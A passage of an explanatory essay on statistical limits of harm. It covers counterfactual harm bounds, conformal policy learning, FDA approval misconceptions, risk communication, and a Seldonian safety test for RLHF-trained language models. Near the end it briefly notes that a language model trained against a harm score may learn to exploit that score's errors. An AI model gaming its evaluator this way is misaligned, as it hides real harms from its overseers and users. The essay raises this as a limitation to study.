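The share who benefit cannot be negative, so the harm rate is at least p0 − p1. Together,

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ harm rate ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

If 50% recover without the treatment and 60% with it, the harm rate may be anywhere from 0 to 40%. The following table shows the two extremes:

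| Type of patient | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers only with the treatment | 10% | 50% |
| Recovers only without it | 0% | 40% |
| Recovers either way | 50% | 10% |
| Recovers neither way | 40% | 0% |

A larger trial would measure the two recovery rates more precisely, but the possible share of patients harmed would still range from about 0 to 40%. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, point out that this range shrinks to a single value only if the outcome is certain with the treatment or without it, which they call "a most unusual state of affairs". But the range is narrow when bad outcomes are rare. If 99% of treated patients do well, the treatment cannot harm more than 1%.

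Knowing patients' traits can also narrow the range. Suppose half of the patients have mild disease, and 90% of them recover without the treatment and 95% with it. In the other half, 10% recover without it and 25% with it. The overall rates are still 50% and 60%, but the treatment can harm at most 5% of the first half and 10% of the second, or 7.5% of all patients.

### What patients' own choices reveal

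Mueller and Pearl show that a survey of patients who choose for themselves can narrow the range further. In their invented example, a trial finds that a drug for a deadly disease raises survival from 21% to 49% for both men and women. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose the drug. Among men, 70% survive whether or not they choose the drug. Among women, 27% of those who choose the drug survive, compared with 70% of those who avoid it.

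Men who choose the drug and survive make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. In the trial, 49% of men on the drug survived, so these men account for all the survivors. The 30% of men who would avoid the drug must therefore all die if they take it. Without it, 70% of them survive, so the drug would kill 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. By similar reasoning, it would save 49% of men and 28% of women, and harm no women. Mueller and Pearl conclude that women should take the drug without hesitation but that men face a difficult decision, although the trial found no difference between the sexes.

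The calculation assumes that the trial and the survey cover the same kind of patients, and that patients respond to the drug the same way in both. Dawid and Senn consider this implausible. They cite TARGET, an arthritis trial made up of two nearly identical sub-studies. Patients in one sub-study still differed in important ways from those in the other at the start, and outcomes for patients on the same drug also differed between the two.

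### Conformal policy learning

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, propose a method that needs only a randomized trial with good and bad outcomes. It decides whether to treat each new person so that

Pr(the new person receives the treatment and it harms them) ≤ α

The user chooses α, the largest share of people the treatment rule may harm, for example 5%. The method tries to achieve as many good outcomes as this limit allows, because treating a random 5% of people would also satisfy the limit but help very few.

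Jin and Egami regard each decision as a test of the hypothesis that the treatment would harm the person. The person receives it only if the evidence against harm is strong enough. To prepare the test, they split the trial data into two parts and use the first to train models that predict a person's chance of a good outcome with and without the treatment. From these predictions they calculate the expected benefit and, using the upper bound above, the highest possible harm rate among similar people. They then rank people by the expected benefit divided by this rate.

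The second part of the data is for calibration. Nobody knows which of these people the treatment would harm, so the method uses an observable stand-in. It flags everyone who received the treatment and did badly, and everyone who didn't receive it and did well. This includes everyone the treatment would harm, whether or not they received it, but also many others, so the flags overstate the harm.

To reduce the overstatement, the method calibrates on whichever group gives fewer false alarms. Among patients with mild disease in the earlier example, only 5% of the treated would get a flag, compared with 90% of the untreated, so the method keeps the treated patients and drops the untreated ones. For the sicker patients it does the opposite, because only 10% of the untreated would get a flag.

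The method then calculates how the new person ranks against the calibration data:

p-value = (1 + number of flagged people who rank at least as high) / (1 + number of people in the calibration data)

The person receives the treatment if the p-value is at most α. With 199 people in the calibration data and α = 5%, the new person is treated only if at most nine flagged people rank as high as they do. With fewer than 19 people, the p-value is always above 5%, so nobody receives the treatment, much as a Seldonian algorithm returns "no solution found" when it has too little data.

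We can see why the limit holds by ranking the 199 calibration people and the new person together and looking only at those whom the treatment would harm. Every calibration person in this group has a flag. The method treats a new person who would be harmed only if they are among the ten highest-ranked people in the group. The new person is equally likely to be any of the 200, so the chance that the method treats and harms them is at most 10/200, or 5%.

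The argument requires the new person to come from the same population as the trial, but the limit holds even if the model's predictions are inaccurate. A poor model ranks people badly, so fewer people benefit.

### Simulations and conversations about conspiracy theories

Jin and Egami first tested the method on simulated trials with 500 to 2,000 participants and a limit of 10%, making harm as common as the success rates allowed. In four scenarios with 200 runs each, the average harm rate stayed close to the limit without exceeding it, even when the models omitted relevant traits. Three other methods exceeded the limit by a wide margin. The simulations put them at a disadvantage, because one was designed only to maximize good outcomes, and another assumes that people who do well with a treatment do not tend to do badly without it, which was false in these simulations.

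If patients or doctors chose the treatment, the guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples, and only if the researchers correctly model either who receives the treatment or how people fare. In a simulation designed to make both models fail, the harm rate moderately exceeded a limit of 5%.

The researchers then used data from an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024), in which participants named a conspiracy theory they believed and talked with a GPT model. The model tried to talk some participants out of the theory and had a neutral conversation with the others. Jin and Egami counted an outcome as good if a participant's belief score was below 50 afterward, which happened for 27.4% of participants after the persuasive conversation and 10.0% after the neutral one. A person counts as harmed if their score would be below 50 after a neutral conversation but not after the persuasive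 one. Under the simple bounds, up to 10% of people could be harmed.

With a limit of 2.5%, Jin and Egami compared several rules on 667 participants whose data they had not used for training or calibration:

| Rule | People treated | Estimated worst-case harm rate | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Conformal, aiming for good outcomes | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
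| Conformal, aiming to treat many people | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

The evidence is weak for Jin and Egami's conclusion that treating everyone violates the limit. The 3.9% figure is an estimate of the highest harm rate consistent with the data, so the true rate may be lower. Its standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so even the worst-case rate could be below 2.5%.

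Compared with treating everyone, the first conformal rule withheld the persuasive conversation from 62 people. By these estimates, this prevented at most about 10 cases of harm among the 667 participants but led to about 13 fewer good outcomes overall.

### One probability in place of two

A two-layer claim about such a rule might be "95% confidence that the rule harms at most 2.5% of people". Conformal policy learning has no separate confidence level. Its single probability, α, covers both the chance that the researchers collect misleading data and the chance that the treatment would harm the next person, so it limits the average harm rate across all the datasets they might have collected.

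People subject to a treatment rule might ask how likely it is to harm someone like them, chosen at random. A limit on the share of people harmed caps that probability. Unlike a Seldonian limit on average harm, it does not let one person's benefit make up for another's harm.

But the average harm rate doesn't show how the risk is distributed. It is 2.5% if every dataset leads to a rule that harms 2.5% of people, and also if 19 out of 20 datasets lead to a harmless rule and the other leads to a rule that harms half the population. The difference matters when one dataset determines the treatment of a million people, because misleading data then affect all of them at once. The expected number harmed is at most 25,000, but the actual number could be much higher.

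The harm rate varies less from dataset to dataset as the calibration data grow. But with 199 people and a limit of 5%, about one dataset in 20 would still lead to a rule that harms nearly 8% of people or more, if the flags did not overstate harm. A user who wants 95% confidence that the harm rate is at most 2.5%, based on α alone, would have to set α at 0.05 × 2.5%, or 0.125%. If more than 5% of datasets led to harm rates above 2.5%, the average harm rate would exceed 0.125%.

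The limit is also a share of the whole population, including people who don't receive the treatment. A rule with a 2.5% limit that treats only 5% of people may therefore harm half of those it treats. This hardly mattered in the conspiracy experiment, because the rules treated more than 90% of participants.

Harm may also fall mostly on one group. In another simulation, the version designed for good outcomes assigned most treatments to a group with a high worst-case harm rate, because that group could also benefit the most. Jin and Egami suggest calibrating separately within each subgroup, which would limit each subgroup's harm rate but requires enough data from each.

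### Repeated decisions and an assumed correlation

Conformal policy learning makes one decision per person. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider repeated decisions, such as which drugs a patient should take each month. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for such sequences of decisions, and its usual goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total outcome.

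Li and colleagues measure harm against a reference action, such as a standard drug combination. Their harm rate is the share of people in a given state who would do worse with the chosen action than with the reference. A second measure, the harm value, is the average size of these losses, with zero for everyone who does not do worse. They don't set a fixed limit on harm but subtract a penalty from each outcome:

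utility = outcome − β × harm rate

The user chooses β, and a higher value gives more weight to avoiding harm. The algorithm estimates the harm rate for every decision in the data, subtracts the penalty from the outcome, and applies an ordinary reinforcement learning method to the adjusted outcomes.

To calculate a single harm rate instead of a range, Li and colleagues assume a particular relationship between a person's outcomes under the two actions. If both outcomes are normally distributed,

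harm rate = Φ(−d / √(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀))

Here d is the average advantage of the chosen action, σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of a person's two outcomes, and ρ is the correlation between them. Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

Suppose the action improves the outcome by 1 point on average and both standard deviations are 2. The harm rate is then 36% if ρ is 0, 31% if ρ is 0.5, and zero if ρ is 1. ρ cannot be estimated from the data, so Li and colleagues recommend trying several values. They also assume that the data include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome.

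They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible drug combinations. With ρ set to 0, the results were as follows:

| Policy | Outcome score | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past treatment | 3.35 | 38.3% |
| Learned without a penalty | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Learned with β = 3 | 5.32 | 12.2% |
| Learned with β = 5 | 5.11 | 8.1% |
| Learned with β = 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |

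A penalty of 5 reduced the estimated harm rate by about 70% and the outcome score by about 16%. These harm estimates depend on the assumed correlation ρ, whereas those in the conspiracy experiment allow for the worst case. Li and colleagues report a harm rate of 26.8% for the policy without a penalty at all three values of ρ, although by their formula it should change with ρ. The results therefore reveal little about how sensitive the measured harm is to ρ.

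The theoretical guarantee is also different. Li and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the learned policy causes about as much harm as the policy with the highest expected utility. That policy's harm depends on β and the available treatments.

### Whether unobservable harm should guide treatment

Dawid and Senn call decisions based on individual harm "dangerously misguided". They think a doctor should choose the treatment with the better chance of recovery, given what is known about the patient. In Mueller and Pearl's example, this means giving the drug to every man, and 49% survive. Suppose a doctor instead considers killing a patient three times as bad as failing to save one. The drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%, and 3 × 21% is more than 49%, so the doctor withholds it. Only 21% of men then survive, which means 280 more deaths per 1,000 men than if all of them had taken the drug.

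Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, make the more general point that if the outcome is death, policies that limit individual harm will usually lead to more deaths than policies that only minimize deaths. The loss of good outcomes in the conspiracy experiment is a milder example of the same effect.

Sarvet and Stensrud contrast individual harm, which they call counterfactual, with interventionist harm, which occurs when a patient receives a treatment that has worse expected results than an alternative for people with the same known traits. Trials can measure these expected results, but nobody can check a policy's record on counterfactual harm, even afterward. They add that medical ethics often judges doctors by whether they took due care, and a careful doctor may still give a treatment that leaves some patients worse off. They do not endorse either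 definition but want policymakers to understand the consequences of each.

Dawid and Senn also doubt that there is always a fact about what would have happened to a patient. If recovery depends partly on pure chance, "this patient would have recovered without the drug" may be neither true nor false. According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), the core of the dispute is that Dawid rejects Pearl's view that any probabilistic causal model can be made deterministic by adding unobserved variables.

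One reply is that deaths may not all count equally. Sarvet and Stensrud discuss work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who interpret "first, do no harm" to mean that killing a patient with a treatment is worse than letting one die by withholding it. Dawid and Senn's arithmetic shows that acting on this value judgment can increase total deaths, but it does not refute the judgment, since someone who holds it may accept that increase.

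Mueller and Pearl also replied that only an analysis of counterfactual harm would reveal that the drug kills some men. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, showed that an ordinary analysis using the same survey also reveals this. Among men who would avoid the drug, taking it lowers survival from 70% to zero. If doctors ask each man what he would choose and follow his answer, 70% survive, compared with 49% if every man takes the drug. Sarvet and Stensrud proved that whenever researchers can validly combine a trial with such a survey, the data imply some counterfactual harm exactly when they imply that the treatment is worse on average for those who would choose it or for those who would avoid it.

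This proof concerns only evidence that harm exists, whereas conformal policy learning limits harm that might exist. It may therefore withhold a treatment that nobody has shown to be harmful. If 50% of people recover without a treatment and 60% recover with it, an ordinary analysis recommends it for everyone. With a 5% limit on the share of people harmed and no information about their traits, a rule could treat at most one person in eight, because the treatment might harm up to 40% of those who receive it.

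The upper bound is useful even to people who reject the idea of counterfactual harm. In *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, Shahn and Stensrud (2026) interpret it as the most that any doctor could improve on treating everyone by choosing whom to treat. If 50% of patients recover without treatment and 60% with it, perfect choices might raise recovery by up to 40 percentage points, so it could be worth looking for traits that predict who should go untreated. If 99% of treated patients already do well, better choices could add at most 1 point.

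## What the public takes drug approval to mean

Most patients never see the statistical claims behind a medicine. They know that the FDA approved it, and many overestimate what approval guarantees. A drug can meet the agency's standard even if it makes no difference to most of its users and seriously harms a few.

### Surveys since 2011

Dartmouth physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin surveyed 2,944 US adults for a study published in 2011. According to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, 39% believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

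The sample was better than that of many internet surveys. CBS News' *Puzzling pills* reported that a research firm recruited people by telephone and mail and gave free internet access to those who needed it. The margin of error was 2.4 percentage points.

*FDA Survey Finds Americans Don’t Really Understand Drug Approvals* (Brennan, 2019) summarizes a later survey of 1,744 adults by the FDA itself. More than half knew that the FDA approves a drug when its benefits outweigh its risks. But only 25.1% understood that an approved drug does not necessarily help most people who use it, and 17.5% thought that it would cure their condition. 42.9% could not correctly say that approved drugs may cause harm. That is well above the 25% from 2011, but the questions differed, and the FDA's figure may include people who didn't know the answer.

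Approval does not mean that a drug helps most of the people who take it. For example, the FDA approved the antipsychotic aripiprazole (Abilify) as an additional treatment for people whose depression persists on an antidepressant. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) reports that in the two trials behind that approval, the share of patients with a clinically important improvement was only 11 percentage points higher with aripiprazole than with a placebo. The drug may therefore have made the difference for only about one patient in nine.

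Professionals also misunderstand the standard. In *Pharmacists’ Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, 91% of the pharmacists who answered knew that a drug's benefits must outweigh its harms, but 83% wrongly thought that approval requires clinically significant results, statistically significant results or both. The mistake about statistical significance is understandable, since companies conventionally aim for it, although the law names no threshold. Fewer than 10% of the pharmacists invited took part, so the percentages may not be typical.

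The newest survey concerns a proposed "conditional approval" for drugs with less evidence behind them. In 2024, researchers showed 1,597 people who had been treated for cancer a disclaimer from the proposed law. Craven (2026), in *Study*, reports that 51.6% thought such a drug had been extensively tested for safety, while 12.6% thought it had not. For efficacy, the figures were 55.8% and 11.7%. This is partly because the disclaimer doesn't mention how little testing the drug has had. It states that the drug lacks full approval and that the FDA may withdraw the conditional approval at short notice. The survey had no comparison group without the disclaimer, so the disclaimer may have had some effect.

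Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, interviewed 30 US breast cancer patients. Some took approval to mean that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Others thought it meant that the drug helps most people or is better than the standard treatment. Few knew that the FDA has different approval pathways, some of which accept weaker evidence.

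The FDA's own announcements may contribute to this. *FDA and the Media* examined the press releases for all eight drugs that received accelerated approval in 2014. The agency had relied on a study without a comparison group for seven of them, but none of those seven releases warned that this made it uncertain whether the drug had caused the observed benefits and side effects.

### A few sentences of explanation

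The 2011 study was also a randomized experiment. Schwartz and Woloshin tested whether a short explanation would change which drugs people choose (Medical Xpress, *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits*, 2011).

Participants first chose between two fictional heart drugs. Both were free and lowered cholesterol, but only one was known to reduce heart attacks. Cholesterol is a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for something patients care about. Participants then chose between two fictional heartburn drugs that were free and worked equally well. The FDA had approved one in 2009 and the other in 2001.

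For each pair, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The control group read no explanation. The second group read that improving a surrogate outcome does not always help patients or, for the heartburn pair, that rare but serious side effects may emerge only after many people have used a new drug. The third group read the same explanation and advice to ask for a drug shown to reduce heart attacks or, for the heartburn pair, one with a longer track record.

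| Response | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug shown to reduce heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Would ask for that drug if their doctor recommended the other | 49% | 58% | 61% |
| Chose the older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |
| Said the older heartburn drug was safer | 31% | 45% | 46% |

The explanations changed the choices of about one person in eight for the heart drugs and one in five for the heartburn drugs. Advice made no further difference to either choice. With about 980 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an additional effect of up to about 4 percentage points.

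The experiment did not test why the advice added nothing. A likely reason is that the drugs in each pair differed in only one respect, so anyone who understood the explanation already knew which drug to ask for. Advice might matter more if the safer drug were also less effective or more expensive. No group received advice without an explanation, so the results don't show whether advice would work alone.

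Even with an explanation, 47% chose the newer heartburn drug, although it had no stated advantage. Some may have assumed that newer drugs are better.

### "Common" and "rare"

In 1998, the European Commission recommended that medicine leaflets use standard words for how often side effects occur. Each word stands for a range of frequencies, but readers usually take it to mean a much higher frequency.

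*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomized trials in which participants read a leaflet that gave a side effect's frequency in either words or numbers, then estimated how likely the side effect was. In *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets* (Webster, Weinman and Rubin, 2017), a survey of 1,003 adults in England, participants rated how likely they thought a side effect was to affect them.

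| Word | Intended frequency | Average estimate with words, compared with numbers | English adults who thought the side effect likely or very likely to affect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 | 32 points higher | 51.9% |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 35 points higher | 45.0% |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 11 points higher | 8.1% |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 points higher | 5.8% |
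| Very rare | Below 1 in 10,000 | – | 4.1% |

One of the ten trials, by Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), involved 120 patients who were taking statins, a type of cholesterol drug. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its results. Patients who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its frequency at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% among those who read a number. For a "rare" side effect, the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. In the European scheme, "rare" means less than 0.1%, so the average estimate from patients who read the word was at least 180 times too high. Reading a number reduced the error, but 2.1% is still more than 20 times too high.

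In the trials that reported how many people answered correctly, only 9% to 50% of those who read numbers did, even though the leaflet stated the answer. Büchter and colleagues suggest that some readers have trouble with numbers, while others may think their own risk is higher than average. The second group may have understood the leaflet, which gave a rate for a population, but estimated their individual risk instead.

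Another experiment suggests that assigning the words to higher frequencies would not be enough to solve the problem. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, participants saw a frequency and chose the European term that described it. For a side effect that occurs in 1 in 200 people, 45% chose "common" and only 29% chose "uncommon", the official term. If people thought that "common" meant about a third of patients, they should have chosen a weaker word than "uncommon" for 1 in 200. The words evidently have no stable numerical meaning. People may also use them to express how worrying a frequency seems for a side effect.

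European guidance now combines the words with numbers, as in "common (may affect up to 1 in 10 people)", which may bring back part of the problem. Yang and colleagues describe a trial with 339 participants in which adding the words to numerical ranges raised the estimates for every side effect of the cancer drug paclitaxel, four of them significantly.

### Absolute numbers and drug facts boxes

Numbers can also mislead when they lack a baseline. In 1995, British news reports and letters to doctors warned that newer contraceptive pills increased the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking the pill, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions. According to Büchter and colleagues, the absolute increase was 0.014 percentage points, or about one extra case per 7,000 women.

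Benefits can be exaggerated in the same way. An advertisement for the statin Lipitor claimed that it cut the risk of stroke by nearly half, when the risk over four years had fallen from 2.8% to 1.5%. *FDA and the Media* found that 31 of the 33 major newspaper stories that quantified the benefit of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, gave only a relative change, such as 66% fewer relapses. None gave a relative change for the drug's risk of fatal brain infection, so a reader would compare a large percentage for the benefit with a tiny one for the harm.

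Schwartz and Woloshin developed the drug facts box, a one-page table, to prevent such comparisons. It gives the share of patients who had each outcome with and without the drug, so readers see benefits and harms in the same form. The data come mainly from the FDA's own reviews, which are public but typically hundreds of pages long. The box for aripiprazole shows the 11-point increase in the share of patients who improved beside a 21-point increase in the share who had akathisia, a severe restlessness that makes it hard to keep still. The company's advertisement had listed akathisia among milder side effects such as headache.

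When Schwartz and Woloshin proposed the box, the FDA doubted that consumers would understand the data. In a test with 203 people, 97% could correctly read percentages from the benefits part of the table. Another 274 people saw a full box, with nine rows of data, for tamoxifen, a drug to prevent breast cancer. On average, they answered four out of five questions correctly.

The strongest evidence comes from a randomized trial that Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch published in 2009, in which 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one objectively better than the other. When the advertisements included drug facts boxes, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those who saw the standard versions. The 37-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the boxes clearly helped. But because most drug advertisements contain no data on benefits, the trial mainly shows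 that people choose better with data than without it. Another layout might have worked as well. Schwartz and Woloshin disclose that they co-founded and own shares in a company called Informulary.

US patients still do not routinely receive such a box. The FDA's advisers and Congress asked the agency to consider the box, and the agency replied that it needed at least three more years to study the evidence. Another rule would replace the various sheets that US pharmacies hand out with a different one-page document, but Yang and colleagues still described that rule as proposed in 2026.

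### How often, and how sure

Frequency labels and facts boxes tell patients how often a drug harms people. Patients also need to know how certain that figure is, but everyday language often doesn't distinguish the two. "This drug may cause liver damage" could mean that it damages the liver of 1 user in 1,000, or that researchers suspect it does but don't yet know. A "small risk" could mean a low rate measured in 70,000 people, or no cases among 1,500.

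When natalizumab returned to the market, the estimated risk of the brain infection was 1 in 1,000, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. A leaflet could have used two sentences:

- About 1 in 1,000 people who took this drug developed a dangerous brain infection.
- This figure is based on only three cases, so the true risk could be several times higher or lower, and nobody knows the risk after several years of treatment.

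Patients given only the first sentence might think the figure was settled, while those given only the second would not know whether to worry about a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. The European frequency terms cannot replace either sentence, because the confidence interval covers both "rare" and "uncommon". The scheme includes "not known" for side effects whose frequency nobody can estimate, but it has no term for an unreliable estimate.

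The second sentence also avoids the phrase "95% confidence", which patients could easily mistake for a 95% chance of being safe. The explanation about new heartburn drugs in the 2011 experiment was similar. It gave no probability, only the reason some side effects might still be unknown.

### Understanding of stated uncertainty

*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of stating uncertainty in the United States and Norway. Participants read about a trial of whether wearing glasses reduces the chance of catching COVID-19. Some versions explained in plain language how uncertain the findings were, others used the standard phrases of professional evidence reviews, and the rest gave no such explanation. Half of the versions also gave a margin of error.

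Among people who saw no margin of error, plain language raised the share who understood the uncertainty of the benefit from 21% to 37% in the United States and from 42% to 53% in Norway. The professional phrases helped in the United States but not in Norway.

The margin of error was harder to understand. Depending on the version and country, between 21% and 36% of those who saw it could choose the statement that matched it, so about two thirds or more misunderstood it. Comparing them with participants who did not see the margin means little, because almost none of those participants could choose the right statement without the information they needed.

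Readers may also notice a warning and ignore it. *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* (Büchter, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,633 German adults each read one of eight summaries about a fictional drug for tinnitus, a ringing in the ears. Some summaries stated only that studies indicated a benefit. Others also listed up to three problems with the evidence: the studies were small, their participants had all been exposed to loud noise at work, and the manufacturer had not published all of its results. Of those who read about all three problems, 47% still thought the drug might help, compared with 56% of those who read about two. The difference between those who read about three problems and those who read about one was not statistically significant.

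### Effects on trust

Officials and scientists often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw the figure alone, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

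The average score for trust in the number was 4.52 when uncertainty wasn't mentioned and 4.31 with the range, a difference that could be due to chance. With the verbal statement, it fell to 3.51. People apparently inferred more uncertainty from the vague words than from the range.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish a confidence interval, but the range for unemployment was only about 5% either side of the estimate, while the upper end of the natalizumab interval was 14 times the lower end. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled or halved the range in a second experiment, people's sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed. People may notice that a range exists without paying much attention to its width, in which case a very uncertain estimate of harm would seem about as reliable as a precise one.

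Admitting that the evidence is poor can reduce trust. Holst and colleagues cite two trials in which people tended to assume that evidence was good unless told otherwise. When they learned it was weak, they trusted the information less and were less likely to adopt the treatment or measure it described. This is a reasonable response to weak evidence, and a regulator that wants informed patients should accept it.

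Hiding uncertainty can also reduce trust later. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) gave 328 UK adults a government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines work, worded as either certain or uncertain. After all of them read conflicting information, trust in the government and willingness to be vaccinated fell more among those who had read the certain version. A drug regulator faces the same risk whenever a serious side effect emerges after approval.

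### From hypothetical choices to real ones

Almost all of these experiments asked people to imagine a decision, so participants didn't have to live with heartburn, pay for a drug or risk its side effects. They usually answered within minutes of reading the explanation. Many of the trials of frequency words used healthy volunteers who were easy to recruit rather than representative samples of patients.

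Participants in the experiments also had no doctor advising them. The breast cancer patients Forrest and colleagues interviewed relied heavily on their doctors' judgment when the evidence was uncertain. In the 2011 experiment, 71% of those who read the explanation chose the drug shown to reduce heart attacks, but only 58% said they would ask for it if their doctor recommended the other one. Even fewer might ask for it in a real consultation.

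Yang and colleagues reviewed 27 studies for evidence that regulators' efforts to improve drug information make patients safer. None directly showed fewer medication errors, harmful drug reactions, hospital admissions or deaths. Büchter and colleagues cite an earlier review of whether information about benefits and harms affects decisions to start or continue a medicine. That review found no significant effect overall, but its results were too varied and imprecise to rule one out.

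Only one randomized trial in Yang and colleagues' review measured more than people's beliefs or intentions. Participants took a placebo after reading about its supposed side effects. Of those who read the usual description of how many people are affected, 54.5% later blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those whose description emphasized how many people are not affected. The wording changed how people interpreted their symptoms.

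## Language models and proposals to approve frontier AI

Companies in the United States can release a language model without a regulator's approval, no matter how many people will use it. Some researchers and politicians want to require approval, and many of them take the FDA as their example. A group that includes one of the inventors of Seldonian algorithms has adapted the safety test from the insulin experiment to language models.

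### A safety test for language models

Late in a language model's training, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer. The language model then learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. If one score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, the language model may become too cautious or may help with requests it should refuse.

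Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, trained separate scores for helpfulness and harm. An earlier method called Safe RLHF had also done this, but without a statistical guarantee. The harm score, C, learns from pairs in which people marked the more harmful reply:

P(people call A more harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C(A) − C(B)))

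If reply A scores 2 points higher than reply B, the formula gives an 88% chance that people would call A the more harmful one. The safety test then limits the average score:

g = E[C] − τ

Here E is the mean over prompts and over the replies the model might give, and τ is a limit that the user sets.

The algorithm then splits the data, trains a candidate and runs the usual Seldonian safety test. If the candidate fails, the developer can keep the previous model. The candidate has to meet a stricter limit during training than in the test, because a model that only just met the real limit on its training prompts would often fail on new ones.

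Chittepu and colleagues tried the method on three open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. To check the guarantee, they ran the method 30 times on the smallest model with a limit of 0 and δ of 0.1, each time using 1,000 examples drawn at random from the same dataset. None of the 30 resulting models breached the limit on a large separate set of prompts. By the calculation used for drug injuries, this gives 95% confidence that the breach rate is below about 9.5%, which only just supports the guarantee of at most 10%.

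The experiment shows little about the safety test itself, because all 30 candidates were acceptable and all 30 passed. In the insulin experiment, by contrast, the test had to block changes that did not yet have enough data to support them.

In a second experiment, on a model with 3 billion parameters, the researchers tested five increasingly strict limits, from 0 to −12. The new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the results can't show how often either method would breach a limit. They also had GPT-4 compare the two methods' replies to 100 new prompts. It rated the new method's reply less harmful 46 times and more harmful 29 times, with 25 ties, a difference just short of statistical significance. The new method won more clearly on helpfulness, by 55 to 30.

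### What a pass leaves open

A pass limits the average harm score but not the score of any single reply. Suppose that a harmless reply scores −4 and a dangerous one +16. With a limit of 0, a model could meet the limit even if one reply in five were dangerous:

0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 16 = 0

The researchers count a reply as harmful if its score is above zero. In their own comparisons, 1% to 3% of the new method's replies scored above zero.

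That line is partly arbitrary because the formula for the harm score depends only on the difference between two replies' scores. Adding 5 to every score would fit people's comparisons equally well, but many models that had met a limit of 0 would then breach it. Safe RLHF used extra training terms that push the scores of harmful replies up and those of harmless replies down, which helps fix the zero point, but Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out. A developer who wants a limit with a clearer meaning could score each seriously harmful reply 1 and all others 0, as with dangerous days in the insulin example.

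The guarantee also covers only the harm that the score detects. Like cholesterol in a heart trial, the score stands in for the outcome that people care about. If the people who compared the replies overlooked some kind of harm, the score will probably miss it too. Splitting the data does not solve this problem. The language model is trained to write replies that the score rates as harmless, so it may learn to exploit the score's errors, and the safety test has the same errors because it uses the same score.

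The score rates one reply to one prompt, so it can also miss harm that builds up over a long conversation.

### One conversation in a million

When a product has enough users, even a very low rate of harm affects many people. OpenAI, in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), gives its total as 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that each of them has one conversation a week, and that one conversation in a million is seriously harmful. The rate is invented, but it would mean

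1,200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,200

seriously harmful conversations every week, or about 62,000 a year.

For a user chosen at random, the risk would be about 1 in 19,000 a year. But users probably differ in how vulnerable they are, as patients do. If all the harm fell on 1.2 million of them, each would face a risk of 1 in 1,000 every week, or about 5% over a year.

The safety test would almost certainly miss harm this rare. In the larger of the two experiments, the researchers reserved 4,000 examples for the test. A test of 4,000 conversations would have a 0.4% chance of including even one harmful case. By the rule of three, a developer would need about three million conversations with no serious harm before claiming, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million.

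A developer could generate three million conversations, but judging them would be difficult. If an automatic judge wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, people would have to check about 3,000 false alarms. If it missed some kind of harm altogether, a count of zero would not show that the harm was rare.

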